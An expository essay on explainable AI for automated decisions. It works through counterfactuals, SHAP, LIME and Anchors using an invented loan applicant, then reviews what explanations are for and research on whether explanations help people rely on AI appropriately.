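# What explanations of automated decisions are for: trust, agency and power

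## What is an explanation of an automated decision?

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why a computer system reached a particular result about a particular person. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Some systems follow rules that people wrote, but many now use machine learning, in which a computer derives the rule from a large number of past cases. Researchers were already working on explanations in the 1970s, when MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could display which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. A learned model often contains no such rules, so a research field known as explainable AI has developed to find other ways of explaining its results.

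Four parties recur in the debate. The decision subject is the person about whom the system decides, such as a loan applicant. The decision maker is the institution that uses the system, such as a bank. The developer is whoever built the system, which may be the bank itself or an outside firm. The professional user, such as a doctor or loan officer, works with the system's recommendations. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) gives a finer list of six roles, which includes the people whose data trained the system and the auditors who examine it. The paper distinguishes an explanation, which is the information a system provides, from the understanding a person gains from it, which depends on who the person is. In its loan example, the employee who deals with the applicant only passes on a decision whose logic senior staff settled beforehand. The parties' interests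 also differ. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that applicants who know this will manipulate their scores.

### Two kinds of opacity

When a bank refuses an applicant without giving reasons, it may know the reasons and withhold them, or nobody may know them. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) calls it "shallow opacity" when the institution could find the reasons if it wanted to, and "standard" or black-box opacity when even the experts don't know them.

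When someone chooses to withhold the reasons for a decision, the remedy is disclosure. *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), treats confidentiality as an institutional and legal problem, not a fault in the algorithm. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, add that firms hid their criteria long before machine learning, sometimes for defensible reasons such as protecting a trade secret.

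Disclosure helps much less with what Selbst and Barocas call inscrutability, where the rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person with full access still cannot follow them. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, from which they adapted their categories, lists technical illiteracy as a separate obstacle, since published source code is of little use to someone who cannot read it. A system can be opaque in several of these ways at once. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, is both proprietary and complicated. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that it takes in more than 130 factors.

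### Mara's loan

An invented lender with a very short model shows what the main forms of explanation contain. Mara applies for a loan, and the lender computes

score = 4 × income + 2 × years in her job − 3 × debt

with income and debt in units of €10,000. The lender requires a score of 20. Mara earns €40,000, has held her job for 2 years and owes €20,000, so she scores 16 + 4 − 6 = 14, and the lender refuses her.

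The lender could give her the formula. She could then work out the score that she or any other applicant would get in any circumstances. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) holds that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, which is hard to dispute when the formula has only three terms. But a lender may not want to publish its formula, and shorter explanations are possible.

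One kind of explanation is the counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. Mara is 6 points short. An extra €15,000 of income, 3 more years in her job, or having no debt would each close the gap. So would €7,500 more income combined with €10,000 less debt, which add 3 points each. Wachter and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals can hold at once, and they favour offering several because a single one may involve a fact that the person cannot change.

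Feature attribution instead assigns each input a share of the result, measured against a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, who earns €50,000, has 2.5 years in the job and owes €20,000, for a score of 19. Mara scores 5 points lower, and those 5 points can be divided exactly among the three inputs.

| Input | Points per unit | Mara | Average applicant | Contribution to Mara's score | Change that would reach 20 by itself |
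|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000) | +4 | 4 | 5 | −4 | €15,000 more |
| Years in job | +2 | 2 | 2.5 | −1 | 3 more years |
| Debt (€10,000) | −3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | €20,000 less |

The two accounts treat debt differently because they measure Mara against different applicants, and both are correct. The attribution measures how far she is from the average applicant, who owes the same amount, so debt contributes zero. The counterfactual measures how far she is from a successful applicant, and clearing her debt would get her the loan. The average applicant would score 19 points and also be refused, so Mara could make up both of her shortfalls and still not get the loan. A different comparison group would produce different contributions.

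Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe another form of explanation, principal reasons, which US credit law requires. The lender lists the main factors behind a refusal, in practice no more than four. Mara's list might read "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment".

All of these describe the model. None of them, not even the complete formula, shows why the lender gives income 4 points rather than 3, or whether people with Mara's income really do default more often.

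### From three inputs to hundreds

Mara's lender uses a formula that is easy to explain, and Selbst and Barocas identify four mathematical properties that make it so. The formula is linear, so another €10,000 of income adds 4 points whatever the applicant's starting income. It is monotonic, so more debt never helps. It is continuous, so small changes in circumstances make small changes in the score. It also has only three variables. Selbst and Barocas test understanding by asking whether a person can run the model in her head. They consider this a minimum, since someone can predict what a model will do without knowing why it is built that way.

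One extra rule can complicate both kinds of explanation. Suppose the lender deducts 2 more points from anyone who earns less than €45,000 and has spent less than 2.5 years in the job. Mara now scores 12. Earning €15,000 more would still bring her to 20, as would 3 more years in the job, because either change also removes the penalty. Clearing her debt would bring her only to 18, so one of her three counterfactuals is now false, even though the new rule does not mention debt. The attribution no longer has an obvious answer either, because the 2-point penalty depends on income and job length together.

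A model with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs that might interact in this way, not counting larger groups. A model with few inputs can also be complex. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts: race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Their network had 941 weights, while Mara's lender, which also uses three inputs, needs only three.

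Even if a model is complex, anyone who can run it can find out what it would have done had the applicant earned $1,000 more, as the post from Princeton CITP points out. A reader objected in a comment that some models are so erratic that the answers for an extra $500, $1,000 and $1,500 reveal nothing about $501. Both points are correct. Each answer is reliable, but even many answers together may not show how the model behaves overall.

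### LIME, SHAP and Anchors

A decision maker can deal with this in two ways. It can use a model simple enough to read, such as a short formula, a small decision tree or a brief list of if-then rules. Or it can keep a complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, divide the field this way. Whether a model is simple enough to read depends on its size as well as its type. No one could follow a formula like the one Mara's lender uses if it had hundreds of terms, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe of linear models in general.

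That paper introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME works by feeding inputs to a model and recording the outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals. For Mara, it would generate a few thousand invented applicants who resemble her to varying degrees and collect the model's score for each. It would then fit a simple linear formula to those scores, using only a few inputs and counting the applicants most similar to her most heavily. The weights in this formula are the explanation. For Mara's original lender, they would be 4, 2 and −3, the same as the lender's own. For a nonlinear model, they roughly describe how the score changes with each input near Mara's values, and they may be badly wrong for an applicant in other circumstances. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only this local accuracy, and they concede that a model may be so nonlinear even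 around a single case that no linear formula describes it faithfully.

SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, produces the kind of attribution in the table above. Its name is short for Shapley additive explanations, after a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts with the average score, which is the best guess when the lender knows nothing about the applicant. It then adds Mara's facts one at a time and records how much each raises or lowers the guess. If the formula is linear and its inputs are unrelated, the order doesn't matter, and each contribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between Mara's value and the average. Mara's contributions are −4, −1 and 0.

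With the extra penalty, the order does matter. If we start from the average applicant and add income first, income accounts for −4 and job length for −3, because the penalty applies only once both facts have been added. If we add job length first, it accounts for −1 and income for −6. SHAP averages over all the orders, which gives −5 for income and −2 for job length. Together these account for the drop from 19 to 12.

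Lundberg and Lee proved that among attributions that add up in this way, only one satisfies three conditions. The shares must sum to the model's actual output, a missing input must receive nothing, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. The theorem determines how to divide the total from a given starting point, but not which starting point to choose. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations of inputs doubles with every input added, from 8 for Mara's three to more than a billion for thirty. In practice, SHAP software therefore estimates the shares.

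*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), published two years after LIME, proposes explaining a decision with a rule, which is a small set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the other inputs are. On data from the loan website Lending Club, one rule was that a credit score of 649 or less leads the model to predict a bad loan. The method builds a rule by adding one condition at a time and testing each candidate on invented cases, and it stops when the answer stays the same often enough, 95% of the time in the paper's examples. Among rules that pass, it prefers those that cover more cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, places Anchors at the edge of its subject because the method doesn't give each input a score.

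For Mara, a suitable rule would be "income of €40,000 or less, and two years or less in the job". Under the original formula, the lender refuses everyone who meets both conditions except an applicant with an income of exactly €40,000, exactly two years in the job and no debt. Mara would be that applicant if she paid off her debt. So a rule can be right about nearly everybody and still leave out the one thing that would have changed her result, which is paying off her debt.

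Finding a counterfactual also requires a search when nobody can read the model. The computer looks for the hypothetical applicant closest to the real one among those who would get the desired result. Measuring closeness requires some way to compare a difference in euros with a difference in years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies across the data, then adding up the results.

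### Is a post-hoc explanation good enough?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that a second model built to imitate the original is not an adequate explanation for high-stakes decisions. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so any imitation used alongside the original must be wrong in some cases. If the two models agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the person who receives one cannot tell whether hers is among them. Even when the models agree, the explanation can be wrong. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the US data, could be imitated fairly accurately by a model that uses race. The imitation would match most of the original's predictions but misdescribe how the original made them.

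This is a serious objection to LIME and to any method that replaces the real model with a simpler one. It has less force against counterfactuals, because the lender can run the real model to check that Mara would have scored 20 with €15,000 more. A counterfactual's weakness is that it covers little of the model. Liao and Varshney also defend approximation for some purposes. They say a person diagnosing a fault may need the exact chain of causes, while someone who only wants to predict the next result can manage with a rough rule.

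Much then depends on whether complex models are worth having. Lundberg and Lee assume that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin denies that this holds for orderly data with meaningful inputs, a description that fits a loan file. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results and correct the data brought larger gains. She also reports that three rules using only age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Liao and Varshney agree that the trade-off is not universal, but note that opaque models perform better in many tasks, and that organisations also choose them because they take less work or come ready-made. Rudin adds that there is a commercial reason to prefer opaque models, since a company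 that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that its customers could apply themselves.

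## What are explanations supposed to achieve?

Most research on explainable AI is about what an explanation is and how to build one into a system. Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, observe that far fewer researchers have asked why automated decisions should be explainable. The answer affects what an explanation should contain. For example, a letter that reassures Mara about her lender's methods may give her nothing to use in an appeal.

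Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help the decision subject understand why she got her result, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one next time. Selbst and Barocas found that some people behind legal and technical proposals for explanation value explanations in themselves, others want them to enable action, and others want to use them to evaluate the basis of decisions. Many writers also hope that explanations will give people confidence in a system, and some philosophers think institutions owe explanations to the public as well as to the person concerned. Together these give five aims: confidence in the system, respect for the person as a reasoner, guidance for action, grounds for challenge, and public accountability.

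### Confidence in the system

Wachter and colleagues consider trust essential for society to accept automated decisions. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI wrote that a system is trustworthy only if people can understand why it behaved as it did. Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024) quote this statement in *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI* when describing a widespread assumption that explaining a system helps people trust it.

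The argument for this aim is mostly practical. A system that makes good decisions benefits nobody if nobody will rely on it. But more confidence is an improvement only if the system is reliable. Warranted trust depends on how reliable the system is, so an explanation that supports warranted trust should lower Mara's confidence if the lender's model is unreliable. People can also feel they understand something when they don't. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the example of followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, who no doubt think they understand American politics.

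Trust does not always require an explanation. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) point out in *The Case Against Explainability* that people trust a compass, or the engineer whose bridge they are crossing, for reasons other than an explanation. A lender could similarly try to earn trust by publishing how often its predictions are right, or by letting outsiders test them.

### Respect for the person as a reasoner

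Supreme courts give reasons for rulings that nobody can appeal. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, who examine why legal systems require reasons, see this as a form of respect, since the losing side can still criticise the ruling in public. They quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". On this view, Mara should get an explanation even if she cannot improve her score and does not intend to complain. This is one way to understand the inherent value that Selbst and Barocas mention.

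Respect of this kind requires the explanation to be true. A kind letter with invented reasons might satisfy Mara, but the bank would be managing her reaction instead of giving her real reasons to judge. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also ask whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity, but leave the question open. That question matters less if the bank takes responsibility for the explanation, because its staff chose the system and can defend the system's reasons or admit that they can't.

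### Guidance for action and grounds for challenge

Wachter and colleagues suggest choosing what an explanation contains based on what it should help someone do. Mara might seek recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a better decision. Or she might need contestability, the ability to challenge the decision as mistaken or unjustified and have it corrected.

An explanation can be useful for learning what to change but misleading for finding a mistake. Suppose Mara has a second job that pays €15,000 a year, and the lender's file omits it. Her actual income is €55,000, and her correct score is 22 + 4 − 6 = 20, which is enough for the loan. If the lender tells her only that she needed another €15,000, she may start looking for better-paid work. If the lender also says it recorded her income as €40,000, she can see the mistake and ask for a correction. The reason "Income insufficient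 for amount of credit requested" gives her neither figure.

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) defends a right that covers both uses. It rests on an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to present one's interests and values to decision makers and to adjust one's behaviour to their rules. On her theory, an interest can ground a right if it is important and widespread, if something persistently threatens it (here, opacity), and if the burden of protecting it is tolerable. She is concerned with hierarchical institutions that people don't freely choose to deal with, which describes a benefits office well.

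Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have a right to causal and normative explanations in terms of rules. For Mara, a causal explanation would describe how the lender's rules produced her refusal. A normative one would give the justification for those rules, for instance why income earns 4 points, which even the full formula doesn't show. The drawbacks of requiring such explanations will vary with the decision. A lender can write down its criteria in advance, but a research institute looking for original thinkers may have to discover its criteria as it goes. It might choose worse candidates if it could use only rules that applicants could check.

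In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) ask why the ability to challenge a decision matters. They write about courts, where judges in several countries use AI to analyse case law, predict outcomes or profile the people before them. EU law treats explanation as a way to make challenges possible, but they find that it gives no reason why challenges deserve protection. They therefore compare theories of procedural justice, or what makes a legal procedure fair.

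On a utilitarian theory, challenging a decision is valuable because it corrects errors. Rights-based theories come in two forms. One follows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and focuses on outcomes, while the other, called dignitarian, holds that letting people contest a decision respects them as rational, autonomous agents. Relational theories also appeal to dignity, but they treat the person as a social being whose standing depends on relationships with others. If correcting errors were all that mattered, a court would have no reason to hear a challenge that was bound to fail, but on the dignitarian and relational theories it still has one.

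The choice of theory also affects what an explanation should look like. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can describe how it works in general but not how it reached a particular prediction. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to assess whether cases have legal merit, gives specific reasons for each one. Specific reasons seem more useful for finding an error, provided they are faithful, meaning that they describe what the system actually did. Otherwise, a litigant may use her appeal to contest a reason that played no part in the assessment. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite evidence that language models' step-by-step reasoning can systematically misrepresent the real basis of their answers. Metikoš and Van Domselaar tentatively favour a relational approach, because they think it could best protect people's ability to challenge decisions in practice.

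### Meaningful agency

Meaningful agency is a decision subject's real ability to understand a decision, choose a response and have that response count. It requires more than information, as Mara's missing income shows. She needs the relevant information, which here is the income figure the lender used. She also needs a response that is available to her, such as asking for a correction. Spending 3 more years in her job won't help if she needs the loan this spring. She needs the means to respond, such as payslips, time and enough confidence to write a formal letter. And the lender must be obliged to respond by checking its file and recalculating her score. If it can ignore her letter, Mara may understand the decision and still be unable to do anything about it.

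An explanation can provide the information and perhaps suggest a response, but it can't provide the payslips or oblige the lender to read them. Mara's response would count even if the lender refused her, as long as it really checked the payslips and gave reasons for the refusal. Feeling in control isn't enough, because people can feel in control of an appeals process even when nobody reads the appeals.

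### Public accountability

Lazar, a philosopher, thinks that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, of which the decision subject is only one member. He begins with power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Such power puts people's freedom at risk, makes them less than equals and reduces a community's control over its own affairs. Good results don't remove these problems, even under a wise and kindly dictator. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, which Lazar thinks comes from democratic authorisation.

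He then argues that governing in secret cannot meet these standards. Suppose a town appoints 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people selected, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot establish his authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any. Citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them follow the rules and have the right to govern. This is possible only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions.

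Unlike the explanation Mara wants, this kind mostly concerns the system as a whole. The institution has to be able to give it when asked but need not attach it to every decision. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow it. It should cover the rules and data behind the decisions, whether the system treats like cases alike, and which people were responsible, but it doesn't have to describe the model's inner workings. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent debt notices to Australians when it calculated that they had been overpaid benefits. A class action revealed that it relied on averaging people's incomes, a rule he says it should not have applied.

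One objection is that most patients would choose a treatment nobody can explain over one that doctors understand if it worked better. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in trials, and that their interests usually match those of their patients. Neither is true of many automated decisions. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail based on a prediction, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have been rearrested if released. A second objection is that people will game a system they understand. Lazar accepts that this can justify some secrecy, but suggests giving the explanation to elected representatives instead. That might satisfy the public's claim while leaving Mara with no explanation.

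It is also unclear how far the argument applies to a private lender. Lazar's strictest standards concern power that people use to govern, and his clearest examples are government agencies and large online platforms. It is hard to argue that one bank among many governs anyone. The case would be stronger if every bank used the same score, because a rejected applicant would then have nowhere else to borrow.

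### Would something else work better?

All of these aims except respect treat an explanation as a means to something else, and there may be better means. Alpsancar and colleagues reject the idea that "good AI is xAI" (explainable AI), because an explanation may be unnecessary, inappropriate or incomprehensible to the person who receives it. They distinguish between functional purposes such as debugging, social or economic purposes such as satisfying users, and normative purposes such as enabling people to contest a loan refusal. They think researchers say too little about when each purpose justifies an explanation.

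Scott Robbins argues that the decision needs explaining, not the process that produced it, and that many uses of AI carry too little risk to need any explanation. He also thinks it contradictory to demand explanations for high-risk uses, since people turn to AI there because they don't know which factors to consider. This last objection seems too quick, because a lender that didn't know in advance which factors predict default can still try to find out which ones its model used. Alpsancar and colleagues build on Robbins's work and agree that explanation has no value in itself, but they don't think anyone can sort decisions in advance into those that need explaining and those that don't. How much explanation a decision needs also depends on its context. A refusal that a loan officer will reconsider on request may need little, while the same refusal may need a great deal if it is final.

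Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept in *No right to an explanation* that explanations are sometimes important, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Mara's case partly supports them. If she could inspect her file and have the lender correct it, she would get her loan without knowing anything about the formula. But if the file were accurate and she thought the lender gave income too much weight, inspecting it would not help her. Selbst and Barocas argue that explaining the model would not be enough for this kind of complaint either, because the reasons for its rules lie in how people developed it.

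Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue more broadly against explaining automated decisions to lay people. They find that giving reasons has four functions in law: it improves the decision, supports due process, acknowledges human agency and strengthens the decision maker's authority. Much of this depends on how giving reasons affects a human decision maker. Judges who must write down their reasons think more carefully and worry about what their colleagues will say, but a model produces the same score whether or not another program explains it afterwards. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that automated explanations are well suited only to strengthening authority, which is dangerous because a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a bad decision.

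That argument is strongest for the model by itself. But people still choose the data, set the required score and decide whether to use the system. A lender that must give reasons to thousands of applicants has some incentive to check that those reasons are defensible. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may influence designers and deployers, but they expect the effect to be small and offer no measurements.

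Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also argue that research on explanations has drifted from transparency towards persuasion. Their main evidence is a 2017 survey by Nunes and Jannach of hundreds of papers from several decades. Work that aimed to show how systems function had levelled off or declined, while work on trust, persuasion and effectiveness had grown sharply. Not all of this growth is worrying. "Effectiveness" meant helping users to make good decisions, and "persuasiveness" meant convincing them "to try or buy", which has more to do with shopping than with loan refusals. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues only consider it plausible that the trend continued after 2017. They give a few examples, including an experiment with explanations intended to make people in a simulated self-driving car comfortable enough not to take over the controls.

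### What people say they want

For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2019. Over three hours, participants learned about AI and discussed invented systems for tasks such as diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants and scoring credit. For each task they compared three systems, which mainly traded accuracy against explanation, appeal or oversight.

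Participants mentioned all five aims. Some added that explanations advance human knowledge, and worried that doctors would stop learning about disease if a machine made diagnoses without giving reasons. But participants didn't always want an explanation. For stroke diagnosis, many cared more about accuracy than explanations, and one Finnish participant said a good explanation is little consolation "if you're already in a casket". Some saw no need for an explanation when a camera had photographed a parking offence, and others thought they wouldn't understand one.

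A few people preferred a less accurate system because they thought its mistakes would be easier to overturn. Others wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the chance to ask for an exception on grounds that the official criteria leave out. One American gave the example of a family facing huge medical bills after a child falls out of a tree. No explanation of a credit score can provide that chance, although a sympathetic loan officer might. Such discretion would also let the officer favour some applicants unfairly.

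In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in Austria. Half considered an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment, which a company had developed for the Austrian employment service but never went into use. The other half considered a wristband that monitors the health of older people. Participants had 30 minutes to question a researcher before voting on whether to adopt the system. They included job-seekers and retired people, as well as personnel counsellors and care workers, who would use the systems in their jobs.

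Many of the participants' questions were about the institution and its plans, including why it wanted the system, what would happen after the system was introduced and who would be responsible. An earlier list of questions from AI developers and designers contained none of these. Participants who saw high risks wanted to know about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. The answers made participants more confident in their decisions, but they had difficulty judging how well they had understood. They didn't approve every system the researcher explained. Eleven of the 12 people who considered the wristband voted for it, but the employment algorithm received five votes in favour and six against.

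These studies show what some people ask for, but they are too small to show how common each view is. Woodruff and colleagues used hypothetical cases and sometimes exaggerated the trade-offs to prompt discussion. Ten of the 11 researchers worked for Google or the market research firm Ipsos. The Austrian participants were voting on a proposed system, and someone who has just lost a benefit might ask different questions. Even so, participants in both studies wanted to know or do things that LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals don't help with, because these methods describe only the model.

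### How to judge success

A lender that wants to know whether its explanations work must first decide which aim it is testing.

| Aim | Whom it mainly serves | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the system | Decision makers and developers; also professional users and decision subjects if the trust is warranted | People rely on the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong |
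| Respect for the person as a reasoner | Decision subjects | The person receives the true reasons in a form she can judge, even if the decision stands |
| Guidance for action | Decision subjects | The person can make a realistic change, and it leads to a better decision |
| Grounds for challenge | Decision subjects, including others whom the same error affects | The person can identify a mistake or injustice, and the institution corrects it |
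| Public accountability | The political community | Citizens or their representatives can tell whether the institution uses its power properly, and can act if it doesn't |

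## Do explanations lead professionals to trust AI when it is right?

Suppose Mara's lender asks a loan officer to review each of the system's recommendations before it becomes a decision. The officer can protect Mara from a mistake only by overruling the system when it is wrong, and overruling it when it is right helps nobody. Explanations might help him tell which recommendations are wrong, or they might just make him more willing to agree with the system, whether or not it is right.

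### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by counting how often people follow a system's advice. The results can differ. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that people may accept wrong advice because they trust a system too much, but also by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the outcome. A loan officer who doubts a score might still accept it so that nobody can blame him.

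Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in relation to a particular task or standard, such as predicting defaults correctly or treating men and women alike. A person trusts a model to do this if he believes it can and accepts the risk that it won't. His trust is warranted if the model's real ability causes it. Suppose a large budget pays for both an accurate model and an attractive screen. If a loan officer trusts the system because of the screen, his trust is unwarranted even though the model is good, and he would still trust it if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes with the model, the more of it was warranted.

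Warranted trust in a model can come from its record or its reasoning, just as patients may trust a doctor because she has a long history of correct diagnoses or because she cites respectable studies. An explanation mostly offers reasoning. It can produce warranted trust only if the user understands how the model actually reasons and this matches his own idea of good reasoning. A new loan officer who doesn't know what predicts default could easily read the lender's formula and still not know whether to trust it.

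An explanation can also make trust more selective. A model that is right only half the time overall may be right much more often for some applicants than for others. An officer who learns which applicants those are can rely on the model for them.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a user accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that he rejects. Suppose the officer reviews 100 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 80. He gets a case right whenever he rejects a wrong recommendation.

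| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| All recommendations accepted | 68 | 86 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 15% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 90% |
| Cases the officer gets right | 60 + 12 = 72 | 68 + 2 = 70 |

With explanations, the officer accepts 18 more recommendations. Eight of the extra acceptances prevent a mistake and ten cause one, so he gets two fewer cases right. The explanations would look like a success if we measured only whether he trusted the system more, or only how often he agreed with it.

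Higher accuracy can be misleading too. Suppose the explanations had halved his rejections, whether the system was right or wrong. He would then accept 70 right recommendations and 14 wrong ones, and get 76 cases right. That is 4 more than before, although the explanations haven't helped him recognise any mistakes. The lender would get 80 right by following every recommendation without his review.

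### Explanations without content

In a well-known psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the request was small, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% agreed when the only reason was "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar test with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones, which described the calculations and how certain the app was. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its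 recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

The groups were very small, and the participants had nothing to lose. Jacovi and colleagues would say that a questionnaire does not measure trust unless people face some risk. Salad also isn't a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show that empty explanations lead to mistakes. A later experiment, *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), used an unreliable system and a task whose answers people found hard to judge. Among its 162 participants, those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the predictions.

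Plausible but unfaithful explanations don't always persuade people to follow an AI, though. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with such explanations than when it came with none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and people may be harder to sway on a subject they already have opinions about.

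### Do people and AI decide better together?

Many early experiments found that explanations improved decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people working alone identified deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI and 75% for people with the AI's help. Almost anything that made these people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, as in the example of the officer who halves his rejections.

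Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words chosen with LIME, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

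On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. That difference was not significant, and the explanation made no significant difference on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, the average effect was small because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes by themselves.

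A year later, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested whether making people think first would help. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI, which identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

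When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the three thinking conditions. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the thinking conditions and 49% for people who had no AI. But accuracy across all the meals was almost the same for the two groups with AI, at 56% and 57%, so people in the thinking conditions must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Everyone who received advice also received explanations, so the experiment measured the effect of thinking first, not of explanations.

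### The average effect of explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People who had both AI advice and explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average person to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. Most of this benefit came from the advice, since people who had both outperformed people who had advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, which would lift an average person to about the 54th percentile of the advice-only group.

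Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies most at risk of bias and 0.05 in those least at risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. The gain did not differ reliably between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases. Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so an average near zero could still hide the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found, in which explanations raise accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong.

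Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful interpretation. They re-analysed 74 studies to see when a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people also learned the correct answer after each case, the pairs did better by 0.30. People may need to find out when a system fails before they can recognise the warning signs in its explanations.

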